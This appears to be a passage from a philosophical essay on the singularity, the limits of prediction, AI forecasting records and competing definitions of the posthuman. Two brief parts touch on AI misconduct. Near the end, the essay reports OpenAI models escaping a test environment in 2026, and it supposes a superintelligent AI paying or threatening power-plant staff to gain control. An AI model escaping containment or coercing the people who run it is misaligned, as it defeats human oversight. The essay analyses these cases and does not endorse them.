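The second step resembles the point about chess. Anyone who could have fully stated the theory of relativity in 1890, as a prediction of what physicists would later believe, would already have discovered it. Karl Popper held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the science of his day and could not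 know what people would later learn about growing food.

The third step is too strong as it stands. New knowledge affects some parts of history more than others, and one can predict that a discovery will come without knowing its content, as when a drug company expects some of its trials to succeed. Popper immediately conceded that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. He thought most natural science also takes this "if X, then Y" form. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these.

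Popper also complained that historicists confuse trends with laws. A law holds everywhere, but a trend, such as the hyperbolic growth of world population, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

### Claims that the singularity is inevitable

Popper's argument counts against confident forecasts of a singularity as much as against forecasts of what would follow it. In 1993 nobody knew how to build a machine that could match a person at most intellectual work, so predicting that someone would do so within thirty years partly meant predicting discoveries. A writer who says that the singularity is certain but that nothing beyond it can be foreseen is applying the argument only to what follows the singularity.

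*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places such forecasts between what Popper called "technological prediction" and "prophecy". A technological prediction states what people must do to get a result, such as how to build a shelter that will survive a typhoon, while a prophecy forecasts an event such as the typhoon itself. The singularity has something of both, because people would have to build it, yet it is supposed to lie beyond their understanding. The paper also argues that imagining human life among superior AIs requires more scepticism about our grasp of history than even Popper allowed. Under Popper's limit, somebody may know tomorrow what nobody can know today, but Vinge's limit might be permanent for unaided humans.

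Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace how people came to regard the singularity as certain. As early as 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than how. By 1993 he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Against the objection that every technology eventually levels off, Kurzweil argued that a new one always takes over, so that many S-shaped curves add up to one exponential, and he called the outcome humanity's destiny.

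Kurzweil's law is a trend in Popper's sense, since nothing guarantees that the next technology will arrive on time. Kurzweil's critics can also treat a trend as a law. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks that such growth follows an S-curve and will level off, fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 percent. In the United States it is now around 92 percent. Fisher and Severini contrast strong claims of this kind with weaker ones, such as Bostrom's claim that a posthuman future is likely only if technological trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Popper's argument does not refute the weaker claims, but they are no more credible than the evidence that their conditions will be met.

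Vinge did give a mechanism in 1993, arguing that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got it first. This is better than extrapolating a curve, but it assumes that rivals cannot make and enforce an agreement. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of this kind can also affect the outcome. Believing that rivals cannot agree can help to make it true. Fisher and Severini suggest that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Marx's forecast may have had the opposite effect. McDonough points out that capitalists could read his books and change their practices in time to prevent a revolution.

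### Predicting results without predicting moves

It is sometimes possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess the next move can only look for the best one, so he would make the same guess for both men. His belief that Kasparov is stronger is still meaningful, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win. He can be more confident of that result the stronger Kasparov is.

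In chess, though, an observer knows from the rules that Kasparov is trying to win. When a mind's goal is unknown, greater ability makes the result harder to predict, because the mind can bring about more kinds of result. Predicting what posthumans will do therefore requires knowing what they will want. How much anyone could know about that depends on how they came to exist, for instance on whether engineers had fixed their goals and could check them. A singleton, a single agency able to prevent threats to its own rule, might make the future as a whole more predictable, since forecasters would have to consider one set of goals instead of millions in conflict.

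Some constraints hold whatever the goals are. The firmest are the laws of physics, which are laws rather than trends by Popper's own distinction. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, a gap of about thirteen doublings. If energy use doubled every month, then after little more than a year the economy would have to expand into space, heat the planet as much as the Sun does, or stop doubling its energy use each month. However intelligent the economy's managers were, they would face the same options, although they might find ways to produce more with the same energy.

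Selection is a looser constraint. If many posthuman beings compete and pass on their traits, those that gather resources and copy themselves will become common, even if most of the first generation had no interest in either. This prediction fails if the beings agree to limit copying or if one of them rules the rest.

Bostrom and others have argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final purpose. A mind that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to plant forests both have reason to stay in existence and obtain energy. This makes some behaviour of alien minds predictable, but not all of it. A mind might have a small task that it can finish, or might want somebody to switch it off afterwards. And even if we know that a mind will seek energy, we cannot infer from this whether it will use the energy for theorems or forests.

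### Ordinary social science for strange minds

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed attempt to describe a posthuman society using textbook economics and other social science. An "em" is an emulation, a working software copy of a particular person's brain. Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to make ems before they built human-level AI in any other way. Because an employer could copy a good worker cheaply, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em. Most ems would be copies of a small number of very productive people. The economy might double every month or so, and the era might last only a year or two.

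The starting assumption has held up badly. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems trained on text and other data, without copying anyone's brain, already do much skilled work. These systems still do not match people at everything, so ems could arrive first, but that now looks unlikely.

The argument about wages still holds despite the failure, because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy and that nobody restrict the copying. Hanson's account of how ems would love, make friends and spend their leisure does not, because it assumes they have human psychology. Simon lists brain emulation among the routes to a truly posthuman future, but these ems are still recognisably people, which is largely why Hanson could say so much about them.

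### How well have forecasters done?

Forecasts of AI progress test how far people can see ahead even before a transition. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of these forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

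| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
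| When AI would solve an open problem of the standing of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

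Todd's biggest miss was in mathematics, where progress required new ideas, as one would expect from Popper's argument. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. On the other benchmarks, simple extrapolation would have done well. Todd had often set his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. Popper accepted that trends can be useful in practice, and this one was useful over those eighteen months.

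Adams expected his infinity by 2025, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. These longer forecasts were too early, whereas recent forecasters have been too late, so no single correction would fix both errors. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) explains why skill at short range may not carry over. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions, but they can't check a prediction about 2060 for decades. They may also learn habits that work over months but mislead them over decades, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think.

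AI systems may soon forecast better than people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professionals still ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. AI systems have made the same error as people when forecasting AI itself. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at 5 percent.

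AI forecasters also did much worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. These questions take the "if X, then Y" form that Popper thought predictions about society should take. The institute now studies forecasts of cause and effect with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, though nobody can do this with the arrival of superintelligence.

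*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, a post on Alexander's blog, separates questions that depend on chance, such as who will win a sports match, from those that a sufficiently clever forecaster could settle. Whether human-level AI is within easy reach may be a question of the second kind, in which case better machines could remove some of our present ignorance. But a machine forecasting the behaviour of a much more capable successor would face the same difficulty we do, like a weaker chess player trying to predict a stronger player's moves.

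### What can still be said about posthumanity

In *Re: Black Goo*, an early mailing-list post, Bostrom proposed calling the limit to prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the acceleration itself. He hoped this would discourage people from using the limit as an excuse to close their minds. "Horizon" is also the better image, because what one can see depends on where one stands and which way one looks. Bostrom's later essay *The Future of Humanity* grants that technological forecasts are notoriously unreliable but calls it misguided to give up prediction altogether.

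The safest claims about a posthuman future are about what cannot happen. For example, well-tested physics implies that no posthuman civilisation will send messages faster than light. Conditional claims, such as that wages would fall if workers could be copied, can also be defended if there is good reason to think the condition would lead to the result. Claims that something is possible, such as that humans might lose control of events, require only a coherent account of how it could happen. A claim about what posthumans will value can also be reasonable if it concerns particular minds and rests on evidence of how they were made.

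Detailed pictures of posthuman life, fixed dates and claims of destiny do not withstand scrutiny. There is too little evidence to be sure that superior minds will be kind to us, or that they will be indifferent. So no one can now say unconditionally whether a singularity would end human-centred history, but one can still ask which kinds of transition would end it, and in which of its four senses.

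Being unable to predict history would not by itself stop humans from interpreting it. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the course of the twentieth century, yet historians can explain much of it. Following an explanation also takes less ability than inventing what it explains, which is why students can understand proofs they could never have found. Humans would stop being able to interpret history only if they could not understand events even afterwards, with patient teachers to explain them.

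## What would make a successor posthuman

A posthuman being is no longer human, but philosophers differ on what it takes to stop being human. Some draw the line at abilities far beyond those of people today, others at leaving the human species, and others at the point where something people have made can live without the human world. Some of these lines could be crossed without much effect on who directs history or whom it serves.

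### Abilities beyond the human range

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any living person could reach without new technology. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the ability to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as appreciating music or mathematics. Emotion is the ability to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

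A successor needs only one such capacity to be posthuman. Someone with an ordinary mind would qualify if they were still vigorous at 200, but not if they had been bedridden since 100. Bostrom describes, for example, a person who feels stronger than ever on their 170th birthday. This person talks with friends in a language that grew out of English but can express thoughts no unaltered human could have.

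The definition sets a level of ability, so a posthuman could still belong to the human species. It does not specify origin, so a sufficiently capable alien would qualify unless the definition also required posthumans to come from humans or their technology. The baseline is today's people with today's tools; compared with people in 1750, anyone with a smartphone has an extraordinary memory.

Bostrom has separately defined a posthuman *condition*, which applies to a whole civilisation. At least one of the following must hold:

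- The population exceeds one trillion.
- Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
- A large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum.
- Most people have near-complete control over what their senses receive, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering has become rare.
- Some other change of comparable size or depth has taken place.

He admits the list is vague and arbitrary. A trillion people is about 120 times the present population. If people kept the death rate of a 20-year-old for life, they would live about a thousand years on average, so ending ageing would be enough by itself.

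Nothing on the list requires a change in human nature. A trillion ordinary people living in space habitats would form a posthuman civilisation, even though none of them would be posthuman. They could still direct their own history, understand it and run it for their own good. Posthumanity of this kind could therefore arrive without ending human-centred history in any of its four senses.

### The border of the species

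The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, defines humans as members of *Homo sapiens* in his book *Humanity's End*. *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016) quotes his definition of a species as a group of populations whose members can interbreed successfully and "are reproductively isolated from other groups". The test applies to populations, so a person who cannot have children is still human. Posthumans would appear when enhanced people formed a population that no longer bred with everyone else.

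Agar (2010), in *Thoughts about our species' future*, treats enhancement as a matter of degree and calls it radical when it raises human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings", which is close to Bostrom's threshold. This is linked to the species test only by the prediction that people enhanced this much would stop having children with everyone else.

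Agar expects the barriers to interbreeding between humans and posthumans to be more psychological than physical. Falao describes Agar's example of a time traveller who posts an honest dating profile in a posthuman age, alongside the profiles of people far ahead in intellect, maturity and creativity. Agar thinks neither side would find the other appealing. People who never aged might not need children, since they would carry their own genes into the future. But tastes in partners vary widely, and even a modest number of mixed couples could keep the two populations from separating.

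Interbreeding is also a poor guide to what most people care about. Genetic engineers might produce a group of children who could have fertile offspring only with one another. These children could be a new species by this test even if they looked, thought and voted like everybody else. A Mars colony that stayed isolated for long enough might also become a new species without any enhancement.

Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, notes that the idea of a species may become obsolete once most reproduction takes place in a laboratory dish. Bronstein suggests rescuing Agar's argument by treating a species as a group engaged in "a common act of social reproduction". The criterion for being human would then be social rather than biological, and people would be human because they take part in a shared way of life.

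### Leaving the human system

Roden draws a similar social line, but counts far more than people as part of the society. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) calls members of *Homo sapiens* "narrow" humans. The "Wide Human" is the worldwide system that includes them and their languages, laws, cities, domestic animals and machines. Anything belongs to this system as long as it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes something to it. A toothbrush therefore counts as a wide human, and *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) adds the example of a pet pig.

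Roden thinks posthumans would arise from the system of people and their technology, not from the species alone, because neither works without the other. Cities and financial markets need people to run them. People need numerals and methods such as long division to calculate with large numbers, because their inborn sense of number is too weak. Technology may also have shaped human bodies. Dairy farming, which he dates to about 10,000 BC, seems to have favoured genes that let adults digest milk.

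Posthumans would be "wide descendants" of this system. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process and meets either of two conditions:

1. A part of the Wide Human caused it. That part may be biological, technological or a combination.
2. Another wide human descendant caused it.

If a laboratory builds an AI, part of the Wide Human has caused it. If that AI designs a successor, a wide descendant has caused the successor, and the same is true of every later generation, even if no person takes part. All the machines in Good's intelligence explosion would therefore be our descendants.

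Even a kitchen chair has wide descent, and having it does not settle which descendant is the successor. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, treats descending from a system and being recognised as its successor as separate questions. If engineers make two copies of an AI and nothing in their structure or history distinguishes them, no rule based on structure alone can choose between them, so the choice needs a reason other than structure.

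Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of such a being. To leave the Wide Human, something must become able to function and reproduce outside it because of the alteration. A farm pig that escapes into the forest does not meet this condition, because its wild ancestors could already live there.

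Roden restricts the thesis to agents, which he defines minimally as systems that maintain themselves. Without this restriction, every ruin and discarded phone would become posthuman when it lost its human use. His 2018 wording also seems to fix an odd result of the 2013 test. If self-sufficient machines grew an ordinary human child from stored cells and people brought her up, the 2013 test would class her as posthuman by descent, even though she needed human society as much as anyone. The 2018 version requires that the being itself now act outside the human system.

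Disconnection can be gradual. In Roden's main example, people begin to share thoughts through a non-linguistic medium and gradually give up language. They also lose the beliefs that can be put into sentences, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru. Eventually neither group can take part in the other's society, and they split off from us as a new species does. This might happen slowly compared with a human lifetime, and it might stay partial if some of them kept some ability to talk to us. To disconnect, they would also need their own farms and workshops, since a group that cannot talk to us but eats food we produce still depends on the Wide Human.

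These people would have lost one central capacity and gained another, so it is hard to say whether the change enhanced them. Roden therefore speaks only of "alteration". He also mentions the Borg of *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose individual members can barely reflect or act for themselves. Under Bostrom's definition, the collective might count as posthuman even if none of its members did.

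### Doing without a human essence

A more familiar approach would look for a human essence, meaning one or more properties that nothing human can lack. This would make posthumans easier to judge. If the essence included moral deliberation, for example, one way to become posthuman would be to lose that ability, and we could ask how bad the loss would be.

Roden replies that essences play no part in our best explanations of how living things, technologies and societies arise. Natural selection acts on differences between particular organisms and does not require them to match an ideal pattern. Some philosophers of biology therefore treat a species as a single large individual, spread out in space and time. Roden thinks of the Wide Human in the same way, as something a being is either part of or not, whatever its inner nature.

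This is a good argument about *Homo sapiens*, but it doesn't rule out an essence of personhood. One can hold that any person, whether human, machine or Martian, must be able to act for reasons, without making any claim about biology. Roden's more modest remark from 2018 is harder to answer. He says that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is. People can use the disconnection thesis without settling this question, which is a practical advantage.

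### Five cases

The table applies the three accounts to five imagined beings or groups. The gene-edited people can have fertile children only with one another and are otherwise ordinary. The uploaded mind is a brain emulation like Hanson's ems.

| Case | By capacity (Bostrom) | By species (Agar) | By independence (Roden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who lives 500 years in good health | Posthuman | Human, as part of an interbreeding population | Not posthuman |
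| A gene-edited population | Not posthuman, unless the editing also raises a central capacity enormously | Posthuman | Not posthuman while it relies on the wider human system |
| An uploaded mind | Posthuman if it never ages or thinks far better than people | Not human, though the breeding test does not fit it | Not posthuman while people maintain its computers |
| A superintelligent AI that needs human-run power plants | Posthuman | Not human, and never was | Not posthuman |
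| An AI economy that sustains itself | Depends on the abilities of its members | Not human, and never was | Posthuman, if its members are agents |

Bostrom and Agar disagree about whether the 500-year-old and the gene-edited population are posthuman, but neither case threatens human-centred history. Both could vote, write history and argue about the common good with the rest of us. The edited people would differ from us only in whom they could have children with, so it would be strange to say that they are no longer human and that their history is not human history.

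The two AI cases matter more. Agar's criterion cannot separate them because it was designed for animals that breed, and it puts all machines in the same category. Bostrom's cannot either, because it does not consider who runs the power plants. Only Roden's account treats the difference between them as decisive. In 2013 Roden wrote that AI systems were not disconnected, because people had to build and maintain them and human artefacts had to power them. This is still true. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in 2026 reached other computers, which people also kept running.

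Humans could lose control even while machines still need them, just as a king can rule the farmers he depends on. A superintelligent AI might pay, persuade or threaten the people who ran its power plants, and so direct events without becoming posthuman in Roden's sense. Conversely, a self-sufficient colony of machines might leave for another star and let human affairs go on as before. Disconnection is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for humans to stop directing history. It would, however, remove one safeguard, because people could no longer stop the machines by refusing to work for them.

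Roden has since conceded that his thesis provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. His reason is the extreme case of a "hyperplastic" being, which can change any part of itself as finely as it likes without losing the ability to do so again. He argues that ideas such as belief and desire would be useless for predicting what it does, and that we might not recognise it as an agent. He also grants that beings much like this may be impossible. The test for disconnection is still usable for an economy of robots, even if it fails for stranger beings, because investigators could check who mines the metal, makes the chips and repairs the power stations.

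### Are we already posthuman?

Critical posthumanists think that people became posthuman before reaching any of these thresholds. *We Are Already Post-Human* (Gardels, 2026), an essay in *Noema*, presents the case made by N. Katherine Hayles, who wrote *Bacteria to AI*. Hayles argues that people have always depended on other organisms and would die without the bacteria in their guts. They now depend just as deeply on chips, routers and other computing devices. If these all failed, rich societies could not transport food, fly aircraft or run a stock market. People and machines already share thinking and decision-making in what Hayles calls "cognitive assemblages".

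Gardels connects this with a remark by Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, that "we are already in the Singularity". Kelly means that people and machines are merging gradually, with no single moment when everything changes.

Hayles is right that no human being was ever self-sufficient. This counts against anyone who defines humans by their independence from tools and then regards a brain implant as the end of humanity. It also makes Bostrom's human maximum harder to measure, because nobody knows how well a mathematician would reason without having learned notation. But his definition excludes only *new* technology, so writing and smartphones can count as part of the human range. Bostrom notes that Hayles uses a "completely different concept" of the posthuman.

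Hayles calls us posthuman already because people and their devices cannot function apart. Roden starts from the same facts, but in his terms this mutual dependence keeps both people and devices inside the Wide Human. The objection therefore does not refute his account, since he and Hayles largely agree about the present and disagree about what to call it.

A long history of mixture does not show that every future mixture will be harmless. Gardels writes that the symbiosis blurs who or what is in control. It can, but dependence alone does not transfer control. We cannot live without our gut bacteria, for example, yet they do not make our political decisions. Whether history remains human-centred depends on which parts of the mixture make and understand the decisions, and on whose good those decisions serve. If people have always been posthuman in Hayles's sense, that condition has coexisted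 with human-centred history from the start and cannot be what would end it.

### Must we make posthumans in order to judge them?

Roden doubts that anyone can foresee posthumans in detail, because he expects disconnection to be an emergent result of a long process. Nobody could predict that result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. He compares this with the history of computing. Nineteenth-century logicians such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege studied formal languages that later became a basis for programming, but no forecaster of their time could have predicted the effect on the world. After one disconnection, people might be able to predict others of the same kind.

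Roden describes a dilemma he calls the posthuman impasse. If our technology might produce posthumans, it would be irresponsible not to assess what they would be like, because our actions would have helped to cause them and the stakes would be very high. But we may be unable to assess them. For instance, posthumans might have experiences without any sense of being a continuing self. Most human ethics is based on the idea of someone whose life can go better or worse for them, and it is unclear how it would apply to such a being.

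He uses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* to illustrate the difficulty. In the novel, software agents without personal consciousness take over the economy and pulverise inhabited planets for more productive use. Stross, as the author, could decide that this was dreadful, but people who met real posthumans might not be so certain, although the inhabitants of a pulverised planet would surely have reason to object.

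Roden concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves, because we could not make the assessment otherwise. In an earlier summary of the argument, he preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do so, because those who changed themselves might be able to shape posthuman life. He called this "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration".

The obvious objection is that some disconnections could be disastrous, so as a precaution, those who want one should first show that it will not go badly wrong. Bronstein reports that Agar similarly puts the burden on defenders of radical enhancement to show how they would avoid the dark outcomes he describes. If disconnections are unforeseeable, nobody can meet such a demand beforehand, and it would be wrong to create posthumans in order to assess them.

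Roden answers that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A sensible rule must therefore require reasonable evidence of harm. But such evidence will not exist until a disconnection is close, so we have to get close enough to find it. He infers that trying to create or become posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution. The earlier summary puts it more bluntly, saying that precaution is justified only where people know the worst case, which they cannot know with posthumans.

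The blunter version fails because Roden himself lists the rapid extinction of all humans among the possible outcomes, and we do not need to understand what posthumans think or feel to know that this would be about as bad as things could get for us.

The longer reply is stronger because it shows that a blanket ban has drawbacks and that some evidence will come only from work near the threshold, but it does not show that anyone should cross it. By Roden's own account, the warning signs would appear when a disconnection was close, and people could stop there. Knowledge gained after a disconnection might also be useless. Disconnected beings could by definition survive without us, and if they were also powerful and hostile, we would learn that creating them had been a mistake too late to correct it.

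Another drawback of becoming posthuman to find out about it is that the change may alter the standards by which we judge it. Roden acknowledges that we therefore cannot deliberate about the change without pre-empting the deliberation. Similarly, if a drug made people love it, the rest of us would learn very little from a user's praise.

Wanting to know what posthumans are like is a reason to do research, but a weak reason to create independent posthumans. Roden claims that disconnection could come by degrees. If so, people could learn more safely by studying partial cases while humans still ran infrastructure such as power plants. These cases could include minds that differ greatly from ours but can still talk to us.

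## Whether posthuman history would still be our history

If posthumans came to lead events, they might regard the Roman Empire and the French Revolution as part of their own past, in which case human history would have entered a new period. Or they might regard everything before their arrival much as we regard the age of the dinosaurs, as part of the planet's past but not their own. Human history would then have ended, even though events continued.

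Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, argues that posthumanity would deprive history of its subject, and so of the continuity that makes a series of events one history. He starts from what Western thinkers have meant by "history" since the eighteenth century.

### How history became a single story

German writers once used the word *Geschichte* for particular histories, such as those of a town or a war. According to the historian Reinhart Koselleck, it then became a "collective singular", a name for the whole course of human events. He dated the change to about 1750 to 1850, which he called the saddle period. Simon adds that a single story needed a single main character, and that the philosophers of the time gave humanity that role.

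The Marquis de Condorcet, Immanuel Kant, G. W. F. Hegel and Karl Marx each described history as a process that unites a humanity divided at the start. Condorcet thought human faculties could go on improving for as long as the Earth lasted. Kant thought that reason could develop fully only in the species, not in any one person, and that people's rivalry would drive them towards a just political order for the whole world. Hegel described a growing awareness of freedom. In his account, the ancient East knew that one person was free, Greece and Rome knew that some were, and Christian Europe came to know that all human beings are. Marx thought class struggle drove history and would end in a classless society.

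Simon (2019) points out in *The Transformation of Historical Time* that the modern philosophers' new idea was a process of improvement within the ordinary world. Christians had long expected a better world too, but through the Last Judgement, which would end this one.

From the 1970s, feminist and postcolonial scholars argued that this "humanity" had never included everyone. Christina Crosby wrote that nineteenth-century authors had made women the "unhistorical other" of history. Ashis Nandy made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Western idea of history had absorbed everyone, including peoples who had other ways of relating to their past. These critics still left room for smaller stories, such as a history of women or of a colonised people, but Simon thinks posthumanity threatens those as well.

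### Change without continuity

His argument has four steps.

1. A historical narrative needs a central subject that remains itself while its circumstances change. A history of France, for example, can run from Louis XIV to the Fifth Republic because France is there throughout.
2. In the story of history as a whole, the subject is humanity.
3. Posthumanity would not be a new condition of humanity. It would introduce a new subject, with greater capacities, in humanity's place.
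4. Nothing would then remain itself through the transition, so no single coherent story could contain both eras.

This leaves "change without continuity". Simon claims that humanity and posthumanity would not be the past and future of the same thing. His claim is compatible with humans building the posthumans, and with someone listing the dates of both eras in one table.

The argument's first step is too weak to support its conclusion. Simon says only that narratives typically need a central subject, and concedes that theorists dispute whether every narrative must have one. It follows only that a story spanning both eras would be unusual, not that it would be impossible.

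Calling the new era *post*human also raises a difficulty, because anyone who says that posthumans will come after humans and replace them has already put both in one sequence. Simon calls this the "history-paradox" of posthumanity, since the idea relies on historical thinking and defies it at the same time. He leaves open whether anyone can find a better way to relate the two eras.

### How the prospect of replacement unites humanity

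Simon's second paradox is that the prospect of posthumans brings back the idea of a universal humanity, which critics had taken apart. Anyone who claims that posthumans will supersede humanity must treat all humans as one group. But where Kant saw humanity as a potential for history to fulfil, someone looking forward to posthumans sees it as a limitation to overcome.

The critical posthumanist Rosi Braidotti had noticed this kind of unity, but called it merely "a negative category", held together by shared vulnerability. Simon suggests that the threat of extinction may be among the most important features of a new understanding of the human.

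He is right that the threat gives people something in common, but the unity is thin. People aboard a ship share the danger of sinking and may still fight over the wheel. The prospect of posthumanity could also divide people, for instance parents who want to enhance their children from those who want to forbid it. It makes humanity a single subject in the sense that one thing could happen to all of it, but it doesn't enable humanity to act together.

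### Processes and events

Simon's 2019 essay distinguishes two ways of picturing large changes. In "processual" change, something that already exists develops over time, as when a country gradually extends the vote to more of its people. In "evental" change, a sudden event brings a new subject into existence, and what follows doesn't simply develop from what came before. His favourite example of evental change is the technological singularity. Simon believes that Western societies since the Second World War have increasingly expected evental change and lost faith in the processual kind, though he adds that actual views often mix the two.

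The contrast links the speed of a change to whether it replaces humanity as the subject of history, but either can occur without the other. The bombing of Hiroshima changed the world in a morning and left humanity as the subject of history. People who gave up language over several generations, as in Roden's example of disconnection, might become a different subject without any single decisive day. Some biologists think evolution happens in rapid bursts separated by long periods of little change, yet they still tell a single history of life.

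Suddenness alone therefore does not break the continuity of history, so Simon's argument has to rest on humans being replaced as the subject of history. If that argument is right, even a slow transition, such as Altman's gentle singularity, could end human history as completely as an intelligence explosion would.

### The other "end of history"

Philosophers have announced the end of history before, but in almost the reverse of Simon's sense. Hegel thought history had a goal, the realisation of human freedom. Alexandre Kojève, whose 1930s lectures on Hegel influenced a generation of French intellectuals, held that history had in principle reached this goal in 1806, when Napoleon's victory at Jena confirmed the ideals of the French Revolution. Francis Fukuyama revived the idea in 1989, as communism was failing in Europe, arguing that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival as an ideal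 of government.

They meant that the contest over the best political order was settled, even in places that had yet to adopt the winner, not that wars, elections and discoveries would cease. Humanity remains at the centre of history in their version of its end, whereas in Simon's, events continue without humanity at the centre, perhaps faster than ever. He says explicitly that posthumanity would not end change, because it promises more radical change than the Western idea of history ever did.

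A constitution designed for mortal people of roughly equal ability may not suit beings who can copy themselves or live for thousands of years, so the arrival of posthumans could reopen the contest between political systems that Fukuyama thought was over. He later accepted something similar, writing in 1999 that biotechnology might end human history by abolishing human beings, after which a posthuman history would begin.

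### The heirs of the Enlightenment

Transhumanists usually describe their movement as continuous with earlier human history. Bostrom traces it to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. Max More keeps the Enlightenment's belief in progress but drops the idea that progress is inevitable. James Hughes calls the movement a descendant of the Enlightenment that also inherited its contradictions. The biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote an early essay on transhumanism in the mid-twentieth century, went back further, to evolution. He wrote that it was as if man had become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution".

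Simon thinks transhumanists tell this story to make their aims respectable, but that those aims contradict it. His main evidence is two definitions in *The Transhumanist FAQ*. According to one, transhumanists want to improve the human condition, among other things by eliminating ageing and greatly enhancing people's mental capacities. The other describes the study of technologies that would let people "overcome fundamental human limitations". In a short essay, Simon argues that transhumanists want something better than the human condition, whereas the Enlightenment wanted to improve it. He also notes that Kant and Condorcet expected better political institutions to improve people, eventually all of humanity, whereas transhumanists rely on technology.

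That last difference is real, but two definitions are slight evidence for a break in history. Smallpox vaccination overcame a human limitation, and nobody thinks it produced a different subject of history. Simon also groups the first definition with Enlightenment thought, so by his own reading a person who never ages could still belong to human history. Condorcet would have agreed, since he expected the human lifespan to keep lengthening, with no limit that people could specify. If improvement has no upper bound, there is no obvious point at which an improved human becomes something other than human.

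It may well suit transhumanists to claim distinguished ancestors. That is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make it false.

### What else could carry the story

Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, gives a more varied picture of what transhumanists expect. The study covers mainly American sources since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. It finds three kinds of posthuman future, which differ over what moves history:

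- In the *Promethean* future, it is the unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves through technology.
- In the *spontaneous* future, it is the market, which orders knowledge that no one person has.
- In the *scalar* future, it is the rational adding-up of individual interests over the very long term.

All three combine continuity with radical change, and in each, something other than the human species could last through the transition. A person could wake from cryonic storage with new powers and remember the old life. A market could go on setting prices as its traders changed from people to machines. The scalar future could keep a way of counting interests, no matter who had them. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, another study of transhumanist visions, describes the hope of preserving something else, "intelligence and civilization", through a dangerous period.

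These studies show that people can tell the transition to posthumanity as a continuous story, but not that history would actually be continuous. Taillandier concludes that transhumanists have tried to think about unprecedented change in the terms of post-war liberalism. Simon could reply that this is the very habit he objects to, because familiar ideas make the future look more familiar than it is.

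Histories of life and of the universe are a harder test for him, because their subject already changes over time. Big history, a field the historian David Christian helped to found, covers the Big Bang to the present in one narrative. Humans appear very late in it, and there is no reason they should be its last subject.

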